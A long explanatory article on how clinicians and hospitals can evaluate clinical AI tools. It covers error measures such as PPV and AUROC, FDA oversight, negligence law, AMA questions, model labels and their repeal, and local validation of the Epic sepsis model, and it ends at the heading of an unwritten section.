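# How clinicians can check AI tools, and the case for using AI to monitor AI

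## Clinical AI tools, their errors and the ways of checking them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from past medical data and applies them to new patients. It estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, points out suspicious areas on scans and drafts notes for doctors to sign. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for practising clinicians, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write that the people who use these tools did not build them, seldom had a say in buying them and have rarely seen the data from their testing. Clinicians nonetheless usually remain responsible for what they do with the output. They need a way to tell whether a tool deserves trust in general and whether its answer is right for a particular patient.

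Most American doctors already face this problem. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about AI use, 72% said they used it for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Some 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The survey was voluntary and relied on doctors' own reports. The AMA also lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 for the latest round, which may explain a little of the rise.

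In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI running inside their electronic health records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief from ASTP, the US health department's technology office.

### Risk scores, image readers and generative systems

The term "clinical AI" loosely covers software that works and fails in quite different ways. Excluding scheduling software and apps that patients use on their own, these tools mostly give clinicians a risk score, a reading of an image or a piece of text.

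A risk score turns data from a patient's record into a number, usually the probability of some future event. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a well-known risk score that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abdelqader and colleagues report that when researchers tested the model at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

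Risk scores can also go wrong because their developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Several US health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict future costs. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm passed over many who needed help. Checking the cost predictions against actual costs could not have revealed this fault.

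An image reader looks for signs of disease in a scan, a slide or a photograph. One common type checks head CT scans for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, and alerts the radiologist to scans that look positive. It can miss a small bleed or flag a scan that has none. An image reader can also learn the wrong cue, which is a less obvious failure. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical surroundings instead of signs of illness.

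Generative systems produce language. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, while other systems answer a doctor's questions about treatments or research. Most use large language models, which generate text from patterns learned from a vast body of writing. They can invent a finding or leave one out, and the text reads just as smoothly when they do. A scribe might record a normal heart examination that nobody performed. An omission is harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what should be there. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, researchers have not yet established how well the speech recognition in scribes handles different dialects.

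### Which tools a regulator reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, including software that reads medical images. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. That month, a health department spokesperson gave the trade publication MedTech Dive a figure of more than 1,500. Both numbers are probably low. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

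Authorisation is also weaker evidence than it may sound. All but 61 of the devices in Mesko's count came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde's figures are a fair guide to how little of the testing a clinician can look up, but they understate how much has been done, because manufacturers send the FDA other studies and the public summaries omit most of what they send.

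The regulatory status of risk scores is less clear. A 2016 law took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, but a risk score sometimes does. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, gives the example of software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history. This software can be exempt, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event. A sepsis alert would therefore seem to be regulated, but the FDA's guidance has been changing. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the 2022 version ruled out the exemption for any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease, and that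 the 2026 version drops that statement.

The FDA had authorised no generative AI devices by September 2026, the department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive. A lawyer interviewed by the publication said that most companies with generative products keep to work that does not trigger device rules, such as administrative tools. In August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but it is a request for comments and changes no policy. The FDA's reviewers spend most of their effort on tools that read images, while the tools for the uses doctors report most often, summaries and notes, largely reach doctors without review by any regulator.

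### How to measure a tool's errors

To count errors, one needs a reference answer to score the tool against, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's reading. Researchers call this the ground truth. For a tool that answers yes or no, the basic measures are these:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged.
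- Prevalence is the share of all the patients examined who have the disease.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not yet know. A clinician looking at a flag wants the PPV, and the PPV depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

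Suppose a hypothetical AI tool detects brain bleeds on scans with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. One hospital uses it on scans from 1,000 very sick inpatients, 300 of whom have a bleed. Another uses it on scans from 1,000 people with headaches, 20 of whom have a bleed.

| | 300 bleeds in 1,000 scans | 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged (true positives) | 270 | 18 |
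| Bleeds missed (false negatives) | 30 | 2 |
| Clear scans flagged (false positives) | 35 | 49 |
| Clear scans left unflagged (true negatives) | 665 | 931 |
| PPV | 270 of 305, or 89% | 18 of 67, or 27% |

The software is the same in both columns. Among the inpatients, it produces about one false positive for every eight true positives. Among the headache patients, it produces nearly three false positives for every true positive, because a much smaller share of them have bleeds.

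The same thing happens in practice. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* reports a test of Aidoc's brain-bleed reader on 1,446 head scans at a busy trauma centre, with a neuroradiologist's reading as the ground truth. Among inpatients, 30.3% of whom had a bleed, the tool raised 127 correct flags and 9 false ones. In the emergency department, where 6.3% had a bleed, it raised 46 correct flags and 25 false ones, a PPV of about 65%. (The paper prints 68.8%, which does not match its own counts.) The tool's sensitivity was somewhat lower in the emergency department, at 82% against 90%, but that explains very little of the difference in PPV. If its sensitivity there had also been 90%, about a third of its flags would still have been wrong. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding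 detection*, puts the PPV of such tools at roughly 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients.

A tool's sensitivity isn't necessarily fixed, though, and may well be lower for some groups of patients than for others. The Aidoc tool caught only 7 of 13 bleeds among the trauma centre's outpatients, but thirteen cases are too few to say much.

Risk scores need two further measures, because they return a number and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than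 a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC in the external test was 0.63, so it would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63 of 100 such pairs.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a software error halves every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score. The AUROC stays the same because the patients are still ranked in the same order, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will now fail to treat patients whose actual risk is between 20% and 40%.

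None of these measures fits a generative system very well. A clinical note has no single right version, so a reviewer has to look for invented statements and omissions, then judge how much each one matters. The possible inputs and outputs may also be too many to test. The FDA's discussion paper, as MedTech Dive describes it, therefore raises the possibility of assessing generative devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, through examinations, supervision and public reporting.

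### Due diligence, output verification, monitoring and oversight

People use "checking" for at least four activities, and an organisation that does one can easily believe it has done another.

Due diligence means judging a tool before relying on it. A clinician or hospital reads the evidence, questions the vendor and perhaps tries the tool on local patients. Output verification is the checking of a single output for one patient, as when a radiologist examines a scan the tool has flagged or a doctor compares a draft note with what the patient said.

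Monitoring is the repeated checking of a tool's outputs or performance once it is in use. Its main purpose is to detect drift, the change in performance that comes when patients, equipment or medical practice change. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most deployed tools never get a systematic re-evaluation, whereas ASTP found that most hospitals evaluate or monitor predictive AI after introducing it. Both can be true, because ASTP's figure includes hospitals that check only some of their models, and it found that fewer hospitals check all or most of them.

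Oversight is the authority to overrule an AI tool's output or to stop the tool. Different people tend to hold these two powers. A doctor at the bedside can disregard a sepsis alert but typically cannot switch off the software that sends it. A hospital committee away from the bedside can do that. In ASTP's survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which may leave it unclear who would order a tool to be stopped.

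*Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* evaluates software that detects brain bleeds on scans in a trauma emergency department. Of the 432 scans, 52 showed a bleed, and the software found 51 of them. The one it missed measured 4 by 2 millimetres. The software left 342 scans unflagged, and 341 of those had no bleed.

Suppose a hospital checks this tool carefully before buying it. The published results are good, and a trial on the hospital's own patients gives the same figures. Some months later, a man comes in after a fall with a bleed of just that size, and the software does not flag his scan. The hospital's checks were sound. They established that the tool misses about one bleed in 52, but no further testing before purchase would have revealed that his would be missed. Only output verification can help him, which here means that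 a radiologist reads the unflagged scan with some care instead of simply accepting the software's result. The tendency to accept such results without checking them is known as automation bias.

Monitoring would not have saved him either. His case is recorded as a miss only if somebody finds the bleed, and even then the hospital expected one miss, so it should not trigger an alarm. But suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the software begins to miss five bleeds in every 52. The misses fall to different radiologists on different shifts, and to each of them a single miss looks like bad luck. Only a running count will show that something has changed, and someone with the authority to suspend the tool has to see the count and act on it.

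Due diligence is still useful even when radiologists read every scan carefully. The software in the study also flagged 39 scans that had no bleed, 43% of all its flags. A hospital that knows this before buying the software can work out whether its radiologists have time for the extra urgent reads, or decide against the purchase, neither of which a radiologist can do while dealing with false positives during a shift.

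## What clinicians can check before use: questions, labels and the legal duty

An individual clinician's due diligence on an AI tool means finding out, before relying on it, what it is for, which patients the developers tested it on, how often it is wrong and who will notice if it gets worse. Most of this takes some reading, a few pointed questions to the vendor and very little statistics. A hospital's due diligence is more extensive and can occupy several departments for months.

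The American Medical Association thinks doctors should check AI tools before using them. Its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) describes tools with 510(k) clearance as likely to be safe but adds that "careful due diligence is required by adopting physician". The guide isn't legal advice, however, so it doesn't settle how a court would view a doctor who skips these checks.

### What the law requires

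*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines how English negligence law applies to AI tools.

Under the Bolam test in English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The test comes from the leading case, *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy that the hospital gave without relaxant drugs or restraints. The court found no negligence because medical practice on these precautions varied at the time. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, made clear that the opinion must also have a logical basis, so a doctor who follows common practice can still be negligent.

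Suppose a tool reads a certain type of scan more accurately than the average doctor. Is a doctor who ignores it negligent? Berz thinks not, or at least not for that reason alone. A tool that beats the average doctor may not beat this particular doctor, and a good average can conceal poor results for patients who were scarce in the training data. Berz argues that a duty to use a tool arises only when it has all of the following:

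- Regulatory approval, which in Britain means a CE or UKCA mark. Using an unapproved device can itself be strong evidence of negligence.
- Institutional endorsement, meaning a recommendation from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service. A regulator looks mainly at safety and technical compliance, whereas NICE considers whether a product works well enough to justify its cost.
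- Operational transparency, so that clinicians can find out beforehand what the tool is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly.

A doctor who declines to use a tool that meets these conditions needs a reason, such as the patient refusing it or falling outside the group the developers designed it for. Vague unease would not be enough, but evidence of bias in the training data might be.

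Doctors can also get into legal trouble by trusting a tool. Berz imagines a tool for detecting brain tumours early that misses one. The doctor orders no further tests, and the delay does irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor starts from a strong legal position. That position weakens if the doctor ignored a limit in the instruction manual, used the tool outside its intended scope or relied on it for a type of patient it hadn't been validated on. A doctor can look all of this up in advance, and doing so may well determine whether relying on the tool was reasonable.

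A doctor who knows that a tool performs worse for a patient's group may have to tell the patient, but may not have the same duty if there is simply no data on that group. This difference could discourage doctors from asking, but relying on a tool that hasn't been validated for the patient's group could itself be negligent.

Berz proposes how courts should apply older cases to new technology, and a judge might disagree. The article also covers only analytical tools such as risk scores and image readers, so it offers little guidance to a doctor who has signed a faulty note drafted by an AI scribe.

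American malpractice law is mostly state law, but its basic test is similar. Courts generally ask what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done, and they usually need expert testimony to decide. Berz's conditions don't fit the American system exactly. FDA authorisation is the obvious counterpart to regulatory approval, but many tools in everyday use never go through it. No American body has quite the standing of NICE, so a doctor would have to cite a specialty society's guidelines or a hospital's policy. Transparency has depended partly on a federal labelling rule that the government is about to withdraw.

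A US federal nondiscrimination rule applies directly to the users of these tools. Hospitals and practices that take federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. It would be hard to comply without asking what information each tool uses.

### Who pays when a tool is wrong

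The manufacturer or the hospital may be sued as well as the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) describes three common situations. If a clinician follows an obviously implausible output without reviewing it properly, the fault may lie mainly with the clinician. If the software fails despite appropriate use, attention shifts to the manufacturer. If a hospital introduced the tool without validation, training or monitoring, the hospital may bear most of the responsibility. Real cases tend to combine these situations. The review adds that a doctor might be criticized for refusing a tool that guidelines have come to recommend, but could be negligent in adopting a poorly validated one too early.

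Clinicians seem to expect to be blamed if a patient is harmed. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in which British doctors had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin or advise a caesarean section. Actors played the patients, and the advice came from a prototype that only appeared to be AI. When the researchers asked afterwards who would be liable if the patient came to harm, the doctors widely answered that they would be.

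Lawton and colleagues think the doctors are right about British law. They warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for design decisions they had no part in. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and fits software badly, so a patient or doctor would have little prospect of holding the developer to account. The European Union has revised its own law, but the new version won't apply in Britain. Santangelo and colleagues write that it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawton and colleagues want clinicians to remain liable but developers to share the liability. They also want developers to give clinicians the information they need to accept their part of it: the tool's purpose, the settings in which the developers validated it, the limits of its training data and the thresholds at which its answer changes.

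Good records can help doctors show that they took care, though they can also reveal carelessness. As Berz explains, English courts may draw inferences against a party that had a duty to keep evidence and failed to. In one case, the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements. Berz applies this reasoning to hospitals that keep no record of what an AI tool recommended or how the clinician weighed it. It also seems sensible to file the vendor's answers and the version of the label, since both may change before anyone sues. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although Santangelo and colleagues put the start date for AI-enabled medical devices at August 2028.

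### The AMA's five sets of questions

The AMA's guide, written with a group of specialty societies, is for doctors who have no technical training. It covers tools that support clinical decisions and divides the questions into five domains.

The questions about use and users cover what the tool does, in which setting and for whom, and whether its output informs a decision or triggers an action automatically. The AMA gives the example of a primary care practice with software that predicts which patients will need hospital treatment. If the developers trained it on older adults with several chronic conditions, its scores may be misleading when the practice uses it for all its patients. A description as vague as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" should prompt more questions.

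The questions about training and validation data cover where the data came from, whether the patients resemble the doctor's own, and what the developers used as the ground truth. The AMA warns against accepting the word "validated" without details. According to its glossary, developers often use "validation data" for the cases with which they adjust a model while building it, and "testing data" for a separate set that they hold back until the end. Most clinicians take "validated" to mean tested, so a vendor could truthfully say it had validated a tool on 50,000 scans even if it had used all of them to adjust the tool. A doctor can usefully ask whether the developers used the cases during development, and whether any came from a hospital that had no part in development.

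The domain on risks covers known failures, patients the tool is unsuitable for, data security, and who has to review the output. A vendor's claim that a tool has no notable biases means little without separate results for different groups of patients. For generative tools, the doctor should ask when the software is most likely to make things up.

To judge effectiveness, the AMA wants doctors to look at which measures the vendor reports and whether anyone has tested the tool on patients as they came in, rather than only on old records. The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the tool's job. In emergency triage, a doctor may accept more false alarms to avoid missing a critical case. The vendor should also be able to say how the tool compares with what doctors already do.

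The last questions are about workflow and monitoring. Someone has to track the tool's performance after it goes live, and the vendor and hospital may each assume the other is doing it. Doctors also need to know how they will hear about updates and what happens when the system fails. For example, a labour ward that relies on software to monitor the baby's heartbeat needs to know in advance what to do if the software fails during a delivery.

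The guide sets no pass mark, and the AMA says it does not define appropriate risk-taking for any clinical setting. Even if a vendor answers every question fully and honestly, the doctor still has to decide whether a tool that misses 18% of brain bleeds is good enough for the purpose.

### Trying the questions on a brain-bleed tool

The AMA's example of a device with 510(k) clearance is Aidoc's brain-bleed reader, the tool in the trauma-centre test described earlier. It is a good case to work through because much about it is public.

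| Domain | What public sources show | What to ask the vendor or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Use and user | The tool has 510(k) clearance. It sorts scans by urgency, and a doctor must still read them. | Does it work with our scanners and settings? Does it process every head scan? |
| Data | Researchers at one trauma centre tested it on 1,446 scans against a neuroradiologist's reading. | Which hospitals and patients supplied the training data, and how long ago? |
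| Risks | It caught only 7 of 13 bleeds among outpatients. | Which bleeds does it tend to miss? Which patients are unsuitable? Who can see our images? |
| Effectiveness | About 93% of its flags were right among inpatients, and 65% in the emergency department. | Do these results apply to the current version? Do patients get treatment sooner? |
| Workflow and monitoring | Public sources cannot settle this for a particular hospital. | Who receives the alerts? Who counts the misses? How will we learn of updates and failures? |

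As the first row shows, standalone triage tools in radiology notify doctors and reorder the queue but don't mark anything on the image, according to the AMA. A radiologist who receives a flag for a bleed has to find it unaided. A scan without a flag simply keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and a doctor who treats the lack of a flag as a negative result is using the tool for something it was not cleared to do.

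A clinician can also adapt the published accuracy figures to another hospital. The counts from the trauma centre's emergency department imply a specificity of about 97%, alongside the sensitivity of 82%. Suppose that only 2% of the head scans in the clinician's own emergency department show a bleed, instead of 6.3%:

PPV = (0.82 × 0.02) ÷ [(0.82 × 0.02) + (0.03 × 0.98)] ≈ 0.36

Only about 36% of flags would be right, so the department should expect nearly two false alarms for every real bleed the tool flags. This assumes the tool is as accurate on the new hospital's scans as it was at the trauma centre, which only a local test can show.

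For many other tools, more of the middle column would be blank. Few cleared AI devices have a registered prospective trial that doctors can look up, so doctors will usually have to rely on the vendor to tell them whether anyone has tested a tool prospectively.

### What a label contains

A model card, or label, is meant to spare doctors some of this correspondence. It summarises a tool's purpose, data, performance, limits and risks in a standard form. Researchers at Duke University proposed an influential early version for medicine in 2020. Their one-page Model Facts label included directions for use and warnings, like a drug label.

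The United States later made a longer version compulsory for some software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, puts the number of required "source attributes" at 31. They cover the following matters:

- Who built the tool and who paid for it. This can reveal a commercial interest in a particular answer.
- What the tool is for. A precise entry says exactly what the software predicts. The algorithm that passed over Black patients predicted future costs, and a label that said so could have alerted a careful reader to the problem without any testing.
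- Which patients it is for. A doctor can check this against the patient in the room.
- What data it learned from. A label naming a single hospital would have been a reason for caution about the pneumonia reader that failed elsewhere, though it would not have revealed what had gone wrong.
- How the developers validated it and how well it performed. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful here than overall accuracy. If 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, software that never flags anything is 98% accurate.
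- Its known risks and limits. An empty entry more probably means that nobody looked than that the tool has none.
- How the developer will maintain and monitor it. Without a date and version number, a reader can't tell whether the other entries still describe the software in use.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private organisation whose members include large American health systems, designed its own model card and in 2025 was building a public registry of completed cards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, the cards set out a tool's training data, intended use and fairness measures, which compare results across groups of patients. Eleven health systems, including the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, were the registry's founding members. CHAI also planned to have health systems post their own results using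 common measures, so that buyers could compare a tool's performance in different places. These results would be more useful than the rest of the card because they would come from the health systems, not the seller.

### The US label rule and its repeal

The compulsory American label came from a 2023 rule on certifying health records software. According to HHS (2023), the rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information for judging an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, as do 78% of doctors in office practice.

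Its coverage was narrower than those figures suggest. It applied to predictive tools, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training or example data. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers had to provide the information when they supplied such tools as part of certified software. A sepsis score inside the health record would typically have needed a label, but a brain-bleed reader that a hospital bought separately for its radiology department generally would not.

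The requirement took effect at the start of 2025 and will last almost exactly two years. The health department's technology office, now called ONC instead of ASTP, proposed removing it in a broader deregulatory rule, HTI-5. According to Covington's summary, the proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 but still dropped the model card. Pennic (2026) writes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the accompanying risk management requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

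ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate doesn't show what the labels cost.

The argument about the FDA is the weakest of these. As Nonalgorithmic points out, many of the decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule still applies to them, but it places its duty on the hospitals and practices that use a tool and doesn't require the developer to hand over performance figures. Hospitals can still demand the same information as a condition of purchase, and Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into contracts and requiring them again with every update.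 A large health system may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small practice probably doesn't.

### Whether anyone reads labels

ONC's claim that clinicians rarely open model cards is plausible, because a doctor on a night shift has little time to study how a sepsis score was validated. But a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement, and some commenters argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers, since the people who need labels are the hospital staff who choose AI tools and oversee their safety.

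This reply seems fair, because a label is mainly useful before a hospital adopts a tool, and how often doctors open it during care is a poor measure of its value. But the reply doesn't show that labels are valuable. ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, though the requirement had been in force for only about a year by then. To test labels properly, researchers would give purchasing committees the same tools with and without labels and compare their choices. They might also ask doctors to use a tool on patients outside its intended group, to see whether those with a label noticed the mismatch.

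The simulated consultations in Britain give some idea of what clinicians want to know. One doctor said there was "always a question of where are the numbers from". Another, surprised by a recommendation, would have wanted extra time to go through the guidelines. Lawton and colleagues concluded that too little information makes clinicians distrust a tool and too much distracts them from the patient. A 31-item label is too much for a consultation. A doctor might manage to read two or three lines on the intended patients and main limits, with the rest available to whoever evaluates the tool.

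If nobody has tested a tool prospectively or reported its results by ethnic group, those entries will be blank or vague even on a well-designed card.

### Disclosure without verification

A more serious objection is that a label contains whatever the vendor chooses to put in it. Fierce Healthcare reported that, under CHAI's plans for its registry, a listing would amount to a CHAI "stamp of approval" for vendors that had filled out the card correctly. A busy buyer could easily take that for approval of the tool, even though a mediocre tool with an accurate card would earn the same stamp as an excellent one.

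Nonalgorithmic defends labels, but it also offers an example of what disclosure leaves out. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%. That doesn't prove the software was wrong about all the others, since such a system may approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. The essay points out that WISeR's vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which a label could have disclosed. But the approval figures became public because the government kept records of the pilot and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them.

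The objection is correct, but labels are still useful. An honest description can reveal some faults, as with the algorithm that predicted costs. A label also commits the vendor to particular claims. If it gives a sensitivity of 90% and the tool reaches only 75% in the hospital's own patients, the hospital has grounds for a complaint, and perhaps for ending the contract. Without a written figure, the vendor can say that it never promised one. According to the legal analysis, a doctor who relied on a vendor's specific written claim, for the kind of patient it covered, is also in a better position than one who relied on a sales pitch.

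None of this helps if the vendor's figures are wrong and nobody checks them, because a buyer who reads only the label knows only what the vendor says about the tool.

### Whose job it is

Many doctors would object that these checks are the hospital's job. Berz largely agrees, and thinks it unreasonable to expect doctors to judge for themselves how a complex system is built or whether its statistics are sound. Berz's scheme therefore relies heavily on endorsement by a body such as NICE. Santangelo and colleagues also assign validation, training and surveillance to institutions. If 200 doctors in one hospital questioned the same vendor separately, they would duplicate each other's work, and most would do it worse than a good committee.

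Hospitals don't always vet AI tools well before buying them. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people involved in hospital AI in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Even people who had taken part in buying a tool often found the process opaque and hard to reconstruct. Legal, security and data protection staff had a lot of influence, but it wasn't always clear who was accountable for the whole process. Hospitals sometimes left clinicians out of the early stages to protect their time, then ended up with products that didn't suit the work. The researchers found interviewees through professional contacts and formally analysed 16 interviews and group discussions from one German site, which the other sites then compared with their own. The study therefore can't show how common these problems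 are, but it shows that doctors shouldn't assume their hospital has asked the right questions about a tool.

The committee can reasonably take responsibility for checking the training data, the statistics, data security and the contract. The doctor needs to know the committee's conclusions and three things that no committee can settle in advance: whether the tool is meant for this patient, whether the output means what it appears to mean, and who is supposed to act on it. A doctor who doesn't know these things should ask before using the tool. If the hospital can't answer either, it hasn't finished its evaluation.

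A doctor in a small practice may have no committee to ask, so the AMA's questions and the vendor's written replies may be all the due diligence anyone does. The doctor's main power is to refuse to buy a tool, and there is good reason to refuse if the vendor won't say which patients it tested the tool on.

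## Testing a tool on local patients, before and after it goes live

Local validation means measuring a tool's performance on patients at the hospital that will use it. This gives the hospital figures that don't depend on the vendor. Some version of it has to continue after the tool goes live, to detect drift.

Developers usually first test a tool on cases held back from the data they used to build it. Abdelqader and colleagues write that such tests almost always overstate how well a tool will do in practice, and that a good result at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at another. The next hospital may treat sicker patients, or people with more illnesses at once. Its staff may record information differently. If nurses enter vital signs every four hours instead of every hour, for example, a risk score will often be based on old numbers. The two hospitals may also disagree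 about which patients have the disease, which has caused a lot of trouble with sepsis because it has several competing definitions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells health records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic's internal documents gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

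In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, and found the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. They reviewed the model's scores for 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays in the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a new score every 15 minutes. The researchers counted an alert when a score reached 6, a threshold the health system had chosen from Epic's recommended range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

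| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap between Epic's AUROC and the Michigan team's came from how they defined sepsis and its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used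 criteria closer to the government's and disregarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not very useful to a health system or its patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

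A higher threshold would indeed have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. The model raised 38 alerts for each of the 183 patients, and a study of old records can't show whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment for them. If the model needs tuning at every hospital, that is a good argument for local validation.

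The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that shows how much the timing matters. The researchers analyzed the model's scores for 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test for when doctors suspect a serious infection. The scores seem to have reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments in the record. A hospital that tested the model on whole stays would have greatly overestimated its ability to detect sepsis early.

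External validations of the first version at other hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

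### The second version

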